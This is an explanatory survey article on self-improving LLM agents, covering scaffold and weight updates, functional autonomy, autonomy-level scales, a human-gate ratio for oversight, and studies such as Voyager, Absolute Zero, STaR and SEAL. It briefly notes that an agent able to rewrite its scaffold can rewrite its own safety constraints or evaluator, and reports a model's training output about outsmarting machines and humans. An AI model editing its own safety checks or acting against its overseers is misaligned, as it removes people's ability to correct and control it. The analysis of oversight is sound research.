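# Functional autonomy in self-improving AI agents and the limits of human oversight

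## How a self-improving agent is built

A self-improving AI agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that uses its experience to make lasting changes to itself. It might write a note after a failed job and load that note before the next one, add a new program to its tools, or produce examples to train its model further. Ordinary software changes when a programmer edits it, but a self-improving agent does part of the editing itself, so the people who run it no longer choose every change that shapes its behaviour.

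Such systems already ship as products. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen programming assistants, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, that have a documented way of carrying something over from earlier work.

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. It produces an answer by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights so that it predicts enormous collections of text more accurately, then train it further on examples and rewards until its answers are useful. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that should influence an answer must be in the text it receives. This text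 is called the context, and it has a maximum length.

A loop turns the model into an agent. A control program sends the model a task together with descriptions of some tools, such as a command line, a web search or a file editor. The model's output names a tool and says how to use it. The control program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the output declares the job finished or a limit ends the run. Memory is mostly storage outside the model: files or a database, from which the control program copies passages into the context. An LLM agent, then, is a large language model run in a loop that lets it use tools, keep memory and act over many steps. The instructions, memory, tools and control code around the model make up its scaffold. (Many papers say "harness" for the same thing.)

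The idea of a self-improving machine is much older than today's agents. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design more capable successors, but he gave no mechanism. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces the mechanisms largely to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote it. In 1987 he proposed a system that generates and evaluates modified versions of itself, including its learning procedure, and in 1994 a reward-driven learner that could alter parts of its own learning strategy. Related work also let the learner undo changes that had not made rewards come faster. (EURISKO, which edited its own rules of thumb, and the Gödel machine, which requires a proof before each change, belong to the same history.) These systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, where the number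 of possible changes is vast. A language model can propose a change as a sentence or a short program, which greatly narrows the search and also means that people can often read the change.

### Weights and scaffold

Ren and colleagues write the agent at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold (Σ is just a name here, with no summing involved). The scaffold has four parts:

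Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ)

The prompts, p, are the standing instructions that the model receives with its tasks. The memory, m, includes the rules for storing and retrieving it, and T is the set of tools. The rest of the control logic, g, includes code that routes requests, schedules steps or enforces safety constraints. An agent permitted to rewrite its whole scaffold is therefore also permitted to rewrite its safety constraints.

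A separate symbol, X, stands for the temporary contents of a session, such as the conversation so far, a half-finished plan or the output of the last command. X can strongly affect the next action, but it normally disappears when the task ends. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistake halfway through a job has changed only X. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the result: an agent that recovers from a mistake in one session is just as likely to repeat it in the next.

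For a lasting change, Ren and colleagues introduce an update operator U:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁:ₜ, E(π; Σₜ, Cₜ))

In the formula, π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in a given situation, and C is the set or stream of tasks. E is the run of the agent on those tasks, which yields a learning signal, such as a log of actions, a test result, a critique or a proposed edit. U converts that signal into a change to θ or Σ. U also takes the whole history of versions, A₁:ₜ, as input so that the system can return to an earlier version when a change does damage.

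The agent's own activity has to produce the signal, but U may be an ordinary training program that engineers wrote and the agent cannot modify. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) state in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that "self" does not exclude outside teachers, judges or reward models, provided the loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction. Readers therefore cannot infer much from the label "self-improving" about who or what controls the improvement.

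When U changes θ, the result is a weight update. The agent's runs become training data, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to fit them. This usually takes a lot of data and computing power, and the update affects everything the model does. It can damage abilities unrelated to the training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Undoing a weight update means restoring an earlier copy of the weights, which also discards every other change made since then.

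A scaffold update edits text or code without changing θ. It can take effect at once, a person can read the edited file, and deleting the update often, but not always, restores the old behaviour. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of agents that accumulate skills (stored procedures that an agent reuses). Removing the original harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their errors. Scaffold updates can also have wide effects. A misleading note affects the tasks that load it, while a bad rule about when to stop testing affects every task that passes through the control code.

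Some weight updates leave the model's original weights unchanged. In the method of Kansal and colleagues, the agent reflects on a failed attempt, writes up to 24 short training examples and uses them to train an adapter, a small add-on to the weights. For the 27-billion-parameter model in their main experiments, an adapter takes up about 85 megabytes and trains in about a minute and a half on one high-end graphics processor, not counting the reflection and the writing of examples. When a new task resembles an old one, a router loads the matching adapter. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 assistant tasks that call for web search and file handling, success rose from 38.8 to 55.8 percent. A good part of that gain may come from trying again, since three fresh attempts with no stored lesson added 10.9 points over a single attempt. Still, the same reflections raised success by 10.3 points more when trained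 into adapters than when placed in the context. An adapter is about as easy to remove as a written note, but a person cannot read it.

For now, most self-updates are changes to text and code. Zhou and colleagues sorted 108 methods for coding agents by what they mainly change: 51 update memory, skills, tools or context, 43 change the control code and how the work is organised, and 14 update the weights. Only six of the 75 methods from 2026 update weights. The collection is curated, so the counts show where researchers have focused but not which approach works best. The products follow a similar pattern, with no public documentation for any of the fourteen of lasting weight updates derived from a user's own code.

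### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a field to the customer records in its billing program. (The steps in this example have counterparts in published systems.) The agent finds the file that defines the records, adds the field and runs the tests. They fail because the build process generates that file from a schema kept elsewhere and has overwritten the edit. The agent makes the same edit twice more, then reaches its step limit.

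The control program now calls the model again, with the log of the attempt and an instruction to draw lessons from it. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) contains a real example of such an instruction. The model must list success lessons and failure lessons separately, since a failed attempt can include good moves, and either list may be empty. It may not use hidden scores or checker output, or record a failure lesson just because a sensible action got an unhelpful response. These limits make sense because a wrong lesson would carry over to later tasks. For the billing job, the lesson might be: "Files in this folder come from the schema. Edit the schema and run the generator." The agent saves the lesson to a notes file, which changes m.

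The billing agent then builds a tool, a script that checks whether a file is generated and, if so, runs the generator before the tests. In *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), the agent can either issue a command or create a custom tool at each step, where a tool is a script it can run. If the script stays available for later jobs, T has changed as well. Definitions vary a little. Zhou and colleagues also count a tool that the agent reuses only within the same task, while Ren and colleagues reserve the term "scaffold update" for changes meant to outlast the task.

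A week later, someone wants a new field in the supplier records. The control program finds the note because the two requests are similar, and copies it into the context. The agent runs its script, edits the schema, and the tests pass. The model acts differently because it received different text, although its weights have not changed.

Two kinds of code changed in this story, and Zhou and colleagues insist on keeping them apart. The edit to the schema changed the billing program, which is just the job. The note and the script changed the agent. To measure the effect of such a change on behaviour, they take one decision point and compute the distance δ between the old and new agents' action probabilities. It is 0 if every action keeps its old probability and 1 if the two versions would never choose the same action. A positive δ shows only that behaviour has changed. Improvement needs a comparison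 of scores s on tasks q, with both versions working under the same budget B:

ΔJ = E[s(Aₜ₊₁, q; B) − s(Aₜ, q; B)]

where E now denotes an average over tasks and repeated runs. Passing tests on the supplier records show that the billing software works. They leave open whether the note holds for the next folder, and stored lessons do sometimes fail to help. Zhou and colleagues mention CTIM-Rover, which added memories from earlier tasks to an existing program-repair agent and did no better than the original, probably because irrelevant memories got in the way.

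*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) follows an agent with frozen weights through a set of games that come without instructions and change at every level. Between calls the agent kept only the scripts and notes it had written, though it could always consult a full log of the game. Across seven runs, scripts called other scripts 630 times, and only 33 of those calls were to a script from an earlier level. The agent abandoned 74 percent of the scripts it had written before a level change. One of them fixed the board size at 19 by 19 squares when it loaded, so it was useless on the next board. The agent mostly carried over general rules, which it retyped into new scripts. It added to its notes but never revised them, so contradictions accumulated, and it resolved those by checking the log. In these runs the agent did not build the steadily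 growing toolbox that many designs assume, though stored tools are probably more useful in a company's code base than in games designed to change.

### The six learning decisions

Each turn of the cycle depends on six choices.

1. The objective, or what the agent should get better at. In *PRECEPT* (2026), a method for teaching coding agents to write more secure programs, the researchers fixed this in advance: greater security on unseen tasks, without breaking what already works.
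2. The practice tasks. The billing agent learned from whatever the company happened to ask for. Other systems get a training set, and some make up their own exercises. Yang and colleagues arrange the options by how much they leave to the model, from filtering existing data, through acting in an environment, to generating the data outright.
3. The learning method. A single failed test can become a note, a skill, a tool or a training example, and the choice affects how far the lesson reaches.
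4. The evaluator, which is the test, reward or judge that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. Coding agents can often rely on tests. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) a language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, and its verdict determines which instruction the system uses to write the memory. A mistaken verdict would therefore turn a failure into advice on how to succeed.
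5. Acceptance of a change. A proposed update affects nothing until someone or something adopts it. Google's Gemini CLI waits for the user's approval before it applies a memory or skill that it has drafted, whereas Claude Code writes its notes directly and lets users inspect and edit them. Evidence from one task is weak grounds for acceptance in any case. *PRECEPT* updates from batches of tasks because the effect of a change on a single task is indistinguishable from the agent's normal variation between runs.
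6. When to stop. In the pseudocode of Ren and colleagues the maximum number of rounds is an input that comes from outside the loop. An agent that takes notes during everyday work may have no such limit.

Published accounts divide the loop in different ways. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, names four stages: diagnose, propose, evaluate and integrate. It also considers whether people or the system propose, apply and validate the changes. These stages mostly cover the middle of the list. The objective and the stopping point are easier to overlook because people often settle them before the loop starts.

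An agent and people can also share a single decision. The billing agent chose to build a tool, and it kept both of its changes without asking anyone. The company set the task and supplied the tests, and the engineers who wrote the control program had already decided that a failure should lead to a note. Functional autonomy is measured by how many of these decisions the agent makes itself, and how completely.

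## What functional autonomy means and how it is measured

An agent has functional autonomy to the extent that it, rather than a person or a fixed human-designed procedure, makes the decisions that shape its behaviour and learning. The word "functional" indicates that the term covers only who or what makes these decisions, not the agent's inner nature.

The idea comes from *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. It applies metacognition, psychologists' term for thinking about one's own thinking, to learning, which it divides into two levels. At the lower level, the learner works through tasks and learns from them. At the upper level, the learner uses knowledge of its own abilities and the available strategies to plan what to learn and how, then evaluates whether the plan worked. For example, a pupil who decides to spend a week on fractions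 because the last test went badly is making an upper-level decision.

In their terms, control of learning is intrinsic when the agent does this upper-level work and extrinsic when a person or a human-written mechanism does it. Examples of extrinsic control include a fixed pool of practice tasks, a formula that picks the next task, a training method that never varies, and a success measure that someone programmed in advance. The distinction depends on who exercises control during learning rather than on the agent's origins, since people built every agent.

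Liu and van der Schaar want agents to have more of this control. A fixed loop that suits one field may fail in another, since a method that improves reasoning may not help with fine motor skills. A fixed loop can also fall behind the agent it trains, for instance when a model becomes better at producing solutions than at judging them. Both reasons are plausible, but the support so far is thin. It consists mainly of three case studies, and Liu and van der Schaar themselves call for systematic comparisons.

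Their scheme fits the six learning decisions fairly well. Planning covers the objective, the practice tasks and the learning method, and evaluation covers the evaluator. The scheme has no separate place for deciding whether to accept a change or when to stop, although both decisions matter a great deal for keeping control of the result.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) project from current research that agents which can select learning strategies, update their behaviour over time and pursue complex objectives "may exhibit forms of functional autonomy that reduce direct human control". They also write that the learning scheme is still fixed, and that self-improving agents work only on tasks where a computer can check the result.

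Part of the claim is true by definition, because a decision the agent makes is one that no person makes directly. The three abilities also matter more together. If an agent picks a clever strategy but retains nothing, the choice affects only one task. If it also updates itself, the choice carries over to later tasks, and if its objective is complex, it makes many more such choices before anyone sees a finished result. People may still keep a good deal of indirect control, for example by deciding which changes to keep even when they no longer pick the practice tasks.

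### Capability, permissions and motives

Capability is how well a system performs, and a system can perform well without deciding anything. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, gives the example of a highly accurate predictor of molecular properties that neither chooses nor carries out the next step. Conversely, a system may have the authority to run a laboratory experiment from start to finish but do it unreliably. The same distinction applies to learning. A leading model with frozen weights and no memory has no functional autonomy over its learning, while a mediocre model that is allowed to rewrite its own notes and tests has quite a lot.

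The range of actions an agent is permitted to take is also separate from its autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background without supervision, as having low agency and high autonomy. It describes an agent that has many tools, but keeps asking its user for feedback, as having more agency and less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) puts the two properties on perpendicular axes with five levels each, and defines agency as what the system can perceive and affect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for the tools, permissions and systems within the agent's reach, and "agency" for the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. The vocabulary is unsettled, but all three works separate what an agent can reach from how often it must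 wait for a person.

An agent's permissions limit its functional autonomy, whatever its instructions allow. For example, an agent without write access to its test suite cannot choose its own evaluator by editing the tests.

Functional autonomy also does not require motives. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that current agents decide on their next action but have no interest of their own in a task, work only on external inputs and cannot refuse to generate a response. (In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic motivation" means an extra reward for exploring.) An agent can therefore have intrinsic control of its learning without having motives of its own. Whether the lack of motives makes such an agent safe is a separate question.

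*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a numerical profile with four parts. Executive autonomy is how far an agent acts outside the scope of human approval, and evaluative autonomy is how far its objective diverges from its supervisor's. The other two parts measure how independently the agent forms beliefs and how often it starts unsupervised exchanges with other agents. An agent that adopts all its own updates while faithfully pursuing the company's goal would score high on executive autonomy and zero on evaluative autonomy.

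Functional autonomy has a different meaning in psychology, where *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) used the phrase for a motive that persists after the need that produced it has gone.

### Four test cases

A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the boiler on or off, and it can do this for years without anyone's help. Operating without human involvement doesn't give it functional autonomy over learning decisions, because it never learns and so makes none. A "smart" model does learn, recording when people come home and adjusting its schedule, but the manufacturer wrote its learning rule and chose its aim.

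Automated hyperparameter search is a harder case. Hyperparameters are settings of a training run that the training itself does not adjust, such as the size of each correction to the weights. A search program tries different settings, scores each resulting model on data kept out of training, and keeps the best. A simple version works through a list. A Bayesian version uses the scores so far to estimate which untried setting is most promising, so its choices depend on experience. It may make thousands of these choices without human supervision.

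Control is still extrinsic, because an engineer fixed the range of settings, the score and the budget, and wrote the rule that turns past scores into the next choice. Li and colleagues use a slightly different criterion. They put a fixed optimiser at the bottom of their four-level scale when a person or fixed procedure prescribes its iterations, but a simple optimisation workflow can reach the second level if computed results change the next candidate. Bayesian search might qualify for the second level.

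A language model's choices should count as the agent's own, even though people made the model too, because no line of code makes the choice of what to practise, whereas in the search program an engineer can find that line and change it. Engineers can reword the language model's prompt or retrain the model, but then they have to run it to find out what it picks. This is a difference of degree, and some systems will fall in between.

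The third case is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which *STaR* (2022) introduced. It works in rounds, starting from a large set of questions with correct answers and a few worked examples that include the reasoning.

1. The model writes a line of reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning wherever the answer is correct.
3. For the questions that the model got wrong, the program reveals the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
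4. A training program adjusts the weights to fit both the reasoning from step 2 and the successful reasoning from step 3, and the next round begins.

As *Generative Reward Models* (2024) sets it out, the training step minimises

L(θ) = −E[log π(r, y | x)]

where x is a question, r the reasoning the program kept and y the correct answer. The term π(r, y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to that reasoning and answer, and E is the average over the examples kept. Minimising L makes the successful reasoning more probable.

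This works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, a small early model, could not improve this way even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem, because guesses are often right and the filter then keeps poor reasoning along with good.

The model in this loop writes the reasoning that it later trains on, and its successes and failures determine which examples enter the set. Yet it makes none of the six learning decisions. Researchers chose the objective and the questions, the training method never changes, a comparison with the answer key serves as evaluator, every round's update goes through automatically, and the stopping rule comes from outside. Liu and van der Schaar accordingly class STaR as largely extrinsic: the model does not assess its own abilities, weigh up strategies or monitor its progress. (Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, goes a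 step further and picks its own tasks.)

For the last case, suppose engineers add an instruction telling the billing agent to review the week's failures every Friday, decide which weakness to work on, choose between a note, a script and extra training, and write a test to check whether the work helped. Because the agent decides what goes into the weekly plan the engineers required, it has functional autonomy over the practice tasks, the learning method and the evaluator, and over part of the objective. If a developer must approve each update before it takes effect, people still control acceptance.

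### Does an instructed choice count?

On the functional view, the Friday planner is autonomous even though its engineers told it to reflect and plan. Liu and van der Schaar consider an objection to their own definition, that such planning is just another programmed step and calling it autonomous confuses obedience with independence. They reply that the instruction started the process, but the agent makes the decisions that shape what it learns. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) similarly treats autonomy in general as compatible with receiving a high-level goal from a user, provided that the agent remains the main decision-maker.

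The reply holds only where the instruction leaves real alternatives. An agent that can choose only between a short note and a slightly longer one has very little to decide. In practice, one would want to know how many different plans the agent could adopt without breaking its instructions, and how much the results of those plans would differ.

A stronger version of the objection concerns training. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* says that trading algorithms on financial exchanges have little autonomy because the patterns they produce follow from human design choices. A critic could say the same about a language model, whose preference for one exercise over another comes from training that people designed. The critic would be right about the causes, but for oversight it matters more who would have to act differently for the system to learn something different next week. A trading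 firm changes its algorithm's strategy by editing it, whereas the Friday planner can change direction without an edit, and the engineers may find out only afterwards.

So the reply is good enough for the practical purpose. It does not make the agent a responsible party or give the company grounds to disown what the agent has learned on the company's instructions.

### Levels by the user's role

Agent autonomy has no standard measure, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) group existing scales by whether they assess the tasks an agent can perform without oversight, the role it plays towards the user, or the role left to the user. They treat learning as a separate dimension from autonomy, with separate tests. Functional autonomy over learning falls between the two, so the available measures need some adapting.

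Feng and colleagues developed the most complete scale that grades autonomy by the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and acts only when the user calls on it or approves | Plans and directs the work |
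| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Pauses the work or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Decides nearly everything and turns to the user for obstacles, passwords and consequential actions | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all decisions | Reads the logs and can shut the agent off |

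Their running example keeps the model, tools and request the same at all five levels. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3 the agent drafts a research plan and revises it after comments, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. Because only the design changes, they regard autonomy as something developers choose. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes the level of autonomy as a scaffold setting that can be adjusted for each task and tool. An agent allowed to edit its scaffold may be able to edit that setting too.

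A single autonomy level for the whole agent is too coarse here. In the same session, Gemini CLI's user is an approver for new memories and skills and may be a close collaborator on the programming task. It makes more sense to assign a level to each learning decision. The "user" in this scale can also be another AI agent, so a low level does not guarantee that a person is involved.

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation to find an agent's level. The evaluator sets a threshold T for success, then runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches T, it is at level 5. If it falls short, it tries again while a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4. The user becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches T, and a log of the help given determines the level. Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so they suggest starting at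 the expected level and moving up or down.

Suppose T is 80 percent, and the agent solves 62 percent of the tasks alone, 71 percent with approvals and 84 percent with advice. That puts it at level 3. If T were 60 percent, the same agent would be at level 5. The level also depends on capability, because a better model in the same scaffold needs less help. The procedure therefore mixes the human involvement a design requires with the help a model needs, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate. It is still a useful test of whether an agent can work without people, but determining whether people are in charge requires other evidence.

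Self-updates can make it hard to keep an agent's certification current. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The body would renew the certificate when the agent's environment changes, or when its specifications do, including its model, prompts or tools. Under that rule, the billing agent would have needed renewal partway through a job, when it wrote itself a new tool. Feng and colleagues suggest that renewal could be quicker for minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor.

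Liu and van der Schaar discuss a different kind of evaluation, which measures how well an agent makes the learning decisions left to it. Testers can track how quickly the agent improves over time, measure how efficiently it learns an unfamiliar task, or examine single judgements, such as its estimate of a task's difficulty. Examining single judgements is the most informative method, but also the hardest, because testers must know whether a better choice was available. Testers must also update the tests as the agent changes. An agent could do well on all of these tests even if people could still veto any of its decisions.

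### Code inspection

Assisted evaluation means running the agent, which costs money and can do harm. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried reading the code instead. Using AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, they rated five attributes on three levels each. Two attributes, the actions the system can take and the environment it acts in, concern impact. The other three concern oversight: how the program arranges interactions between agents, whether agents consult a person, and whether anyone can see what the agents are doing. Much of this is visible in the source code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

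Three researchers rated ten applications. Eight allowed agents to execute arbitrary code, and the raters placed seven in the human-involvement category where agents never consult the user. The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on actions, partly because developers add their own tools, which do not appear in the framework's code. With only ten applications, the pilot mainly shows that the method is workable.

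This scale counts the range of actions as part of autonomy, but the definition used here does not. The oversight ratings are closer to what is needed. An inspector could learn from the code whether the agent has write access to its own evaluator and whether updates wait for approval, which are both facts about who can decide. Code inspection reveals little about how the agent uses its freedom, because that depends on the model's weights, its prompts and its notes. If the agent rewrites its control code, the inspection also has to be repeated.

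Cihon and colleagues cannot tell from their ratings whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suspect that the answer depends on what sort of action each approval precedes.

### The gate ratio

Counting approvals is at least a start. Li and colleagues propose a rate of mandatory human intervention:

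R = G / D

G is the number of mandatory human gates in a piece of work, and D is the number of consequential decisions. A gate is mandatory if the ordinary work cannot continue without it. Monitoring, emergency stops, later inspections and constraints set at the start do not count. AutoLabs, which writes and corrects protocols for laboratory machines, has a mandatory gate because a person must verify each protocol before the machines run it.

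Suppose one self-improving system makes 200 consequential decisions in a month and has to stop for approval at 40 of them. Its ratio is 40/200 = 0.20. A second system also makes 200 decisions but stops only four times, which gives 4/200 = 0.02. Judged by the ratio, people are ten times as involved in the first. Now sort the same invented numbers by learning decision:

| Learning decision | Decisions in each system | Gates in the first | Gates in the second |
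|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Practice tasks | 120 | 25 | 0 |
| Learning method | 76 | 15 | 0 |
| Evaluator | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acceptance of changes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| When to stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 4 |

In the first system, people approve about a fifth of the exercises and methods, but the agent alone decides what to get better at, what counts as better, whether the month's changes take effect and whether to continue. In the second system, the agent practises as it likes, but people make those four decisions, and nothing it learns lasts without their consent. The second system may well be under firmer control, even though it has only a tenth as many approval gates.

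The second system is not necessarily safer. Practice can do damage while it is going on, for instance if an exercise involves a live database, and the first system's reviewers have some chance of noticing. In the second system, a reviewer accepts or rejects a whole month of changes at once, which protects nobody if the reviewer cannot follow them. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever they see, yet a careless approval adds as much to G as a careful one.

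The denominator also depends on what counts as a decision. If an engineer logs every tool call as a decision, 200 decisions might become 2,000, and the second system's ratio drops to 0.002 although the system hasn't changed. Two systems are comparable only if their decisions are counted in the same way, and someone other than the agent should do the counting.

A low ratio also doesn't prove functional autonomy. STaR can run for many rounds without a human gate, which gives it a ratio of zero, but its model makes no decisions about its own learning. R measures how often people intervene during the work. It doesn't show whether the agent or a fixed procedure decides when they don't, so that has to be established separately for each of the six decisions.

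## Agents that choose what and how to learn

### Practice tasks

In STaR, people supplied every question the model practised on. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 set the tasks instead. The agent plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed ending in which players gather materials and craft tools that let them reach better materials. GPT-4's weights did not change, so the agent stored everything it learned in a library of small programs.

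To get a new task, the control program sends GPT-4 a standing goal (to discover as many diverse things as possible), the character's state, the completed and failed tasks, and a warning that the next task should not be too hard. GPT-4 proposes a task and writes a program to carry it out. The game returns error messages and progress reports, and GPT-4, in a second call, judges whether the task is done and suggests corrections if it isn't. A program that passes goes into the library with a short description, so that it can be found and built on in later tasks. After four failed rounds, the control program asks for a different task.

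In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one, the number of items fell by 93 percent. Random choice is a weak comparison, since it can require diamond tools from a player who has no wood. A list of tasks written by people is a stronger comparison, and it also did worse than GPT-4's choices. Wang and colleagues point out that a fixed list does not adapt to the agent's current situation. An agent that starts in a desert, for example, should learn to harvest sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

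Removing the second GPT-4 call, which judged the agent's work, cut the item count by 73 percent. This check was fallible, and once failed to count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. The task chooser sometimes set tasks involving items that do not exist in the game, such as a copper sword. GPT-4 had also been trained on a lot of online writing about Minecraft, so Voyager's success is little evidence of how well a model would order its practice in a field that few people have written about.

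Voyager's task chooser never improved, because its weights were frozen. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the chooser as well. One model both proposes and solves tasks, and reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely) adjusts its weights for both roles.

The tasks are about short Python programs. The model writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. Nobody has to write an answer key. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 4 and the output is 9. Hiding a different part gives a different exercise:

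- The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- The solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it.
- The solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The checker then tries that program on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

Before a task counts, the program has to run without errors, avoid software packages that could interfere with the machine, and give the same output twice. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's tries that succeed:

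r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

Say the solver gets eight tries. A task that it solves twice has s = 0.25 and earns the proposer 0.75. A task that it solves six times earns 0.25, and one that it solves every time or never earns nothing, because the solver has little to learn from a task that is trivial or hopeless. (Malformed proposals lose points.)

Read literally, the formula pays most for tasks at the edge of the impossible, since a single success in eight earns 0.875. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, and a little algebra shows that they are right. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the average reward over n tries is

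(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the average of 1 − s. The second removes the cases in which every try fails, which would otherwise earn a full point. With eight tries, a task that the solver gets right one time in twenty earns only 0.29 on average, because all eight tries usually fail. The average reward peaks at about 0.65, for tasks that the solver gets right about 26 percent of the time. With sixteen tries, the peak moves to about 17 percent. The model picks the tasks, but people determine which level of difficulty earns the most when they write the formula and set the number of tries.

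The method raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with seven billion weights, from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of the coding and mathematics benchmarks of the time. The best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6. Mathematics improved most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing before it proposed its first task.

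On the general-purpose version of the same model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. The average still reached 45.4 when the researchers left the proposer untrained and simply prompted it for tasks, and 43.3 when they kept only the exercise of predicting outputs. Training the proposer to choose tasks therefore added 1.4 points, while the researchers' decision to use three types of exercise added 3.5. These comparisons come from one small model, and the smaller difference could be partly chance, but they suggest that a capable model can set useful exercises without being trained to do so.

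Zhao and colleagues also saw a version of Meta's Llama model produce a few alarming passages during training, including one about aiming to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. A few odd passages are not enough evidence to determine whether self-training erodes safe behaviour; that would require systematic tests before and after the training.

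### How SEAL writes its own lessons

Both systems so far learn in a fixed way: Voyager always stores a program, and Absolute Zero always runs the same training algorithm. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets the model decide part of the method. A model can answer questions about a passage in its context, but training it on the raw passage hardly helps it answer them later from memory. SEAL therefore trains the model to rewrite the passage as notes that work as training data, much as students rewrite a textbook as notes.

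The notes, together with any training settings that the model chooses, make up a self-edit. One round goes like this:

1. The control program gives the model a passage.
2. The model writes several alternative self-edits. For a passage, each is a list of statements that follow from the text.
3. For each self-edit, a training program takes a copy of the model and trains an adapter on the notes.
4. Each updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
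5. A scoring program compares the results with those of the original model. A self-edit can earn a reward of 1 if it raised the score, and otherwise earns 0. In the passage experiment, only the self-edit with the largest improvement earns the 1.
6. The training program returns to the original model and trains it to produce the rewarded self-edits more often. The next round starts from there.

SEAL therefore has two loops. The inner loop (steps 3 and 4) puts the content of one passage into a copy of the model. The outer loop changes how the model writes notes about any passage. In symbols, the outer loop looks for weights θ that maximise

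E[r(SE, τ, θ)]

where SE is a self-edit that the model with weights θ wrote, τ is the set of questions, and E is the average over passages and self-edits. The reward depends on θ because the same notes can help one version of the model and do nothing for the next. For this reason each round needs fresh self-edits, scored on the current model. The researchers tried two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and found them unstable, so they settled on a simpler recipe like STaR's, except that it keeps notes that led to a better model instead of reasoning that led to a correct answer.

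The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions. Each round covered 50 passages with five self-edits each, and the reported model was trained for two rounds. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly without the passage, first after learning one passage at a time and then after learning 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
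|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and notes by the same model, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and notes by the SEAL-trained model | 47.0 | 43.8 |

For single passages, using notes added 6.2 points, and training the note-writer added another 7.3. The trained note-writer's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is too small to mean much on single passages, but it grows to 4.4 points with 200 passages. Further rounds of training added little. The model seems to have settled quickly on one good method, breaking a passage into short, simple facts.

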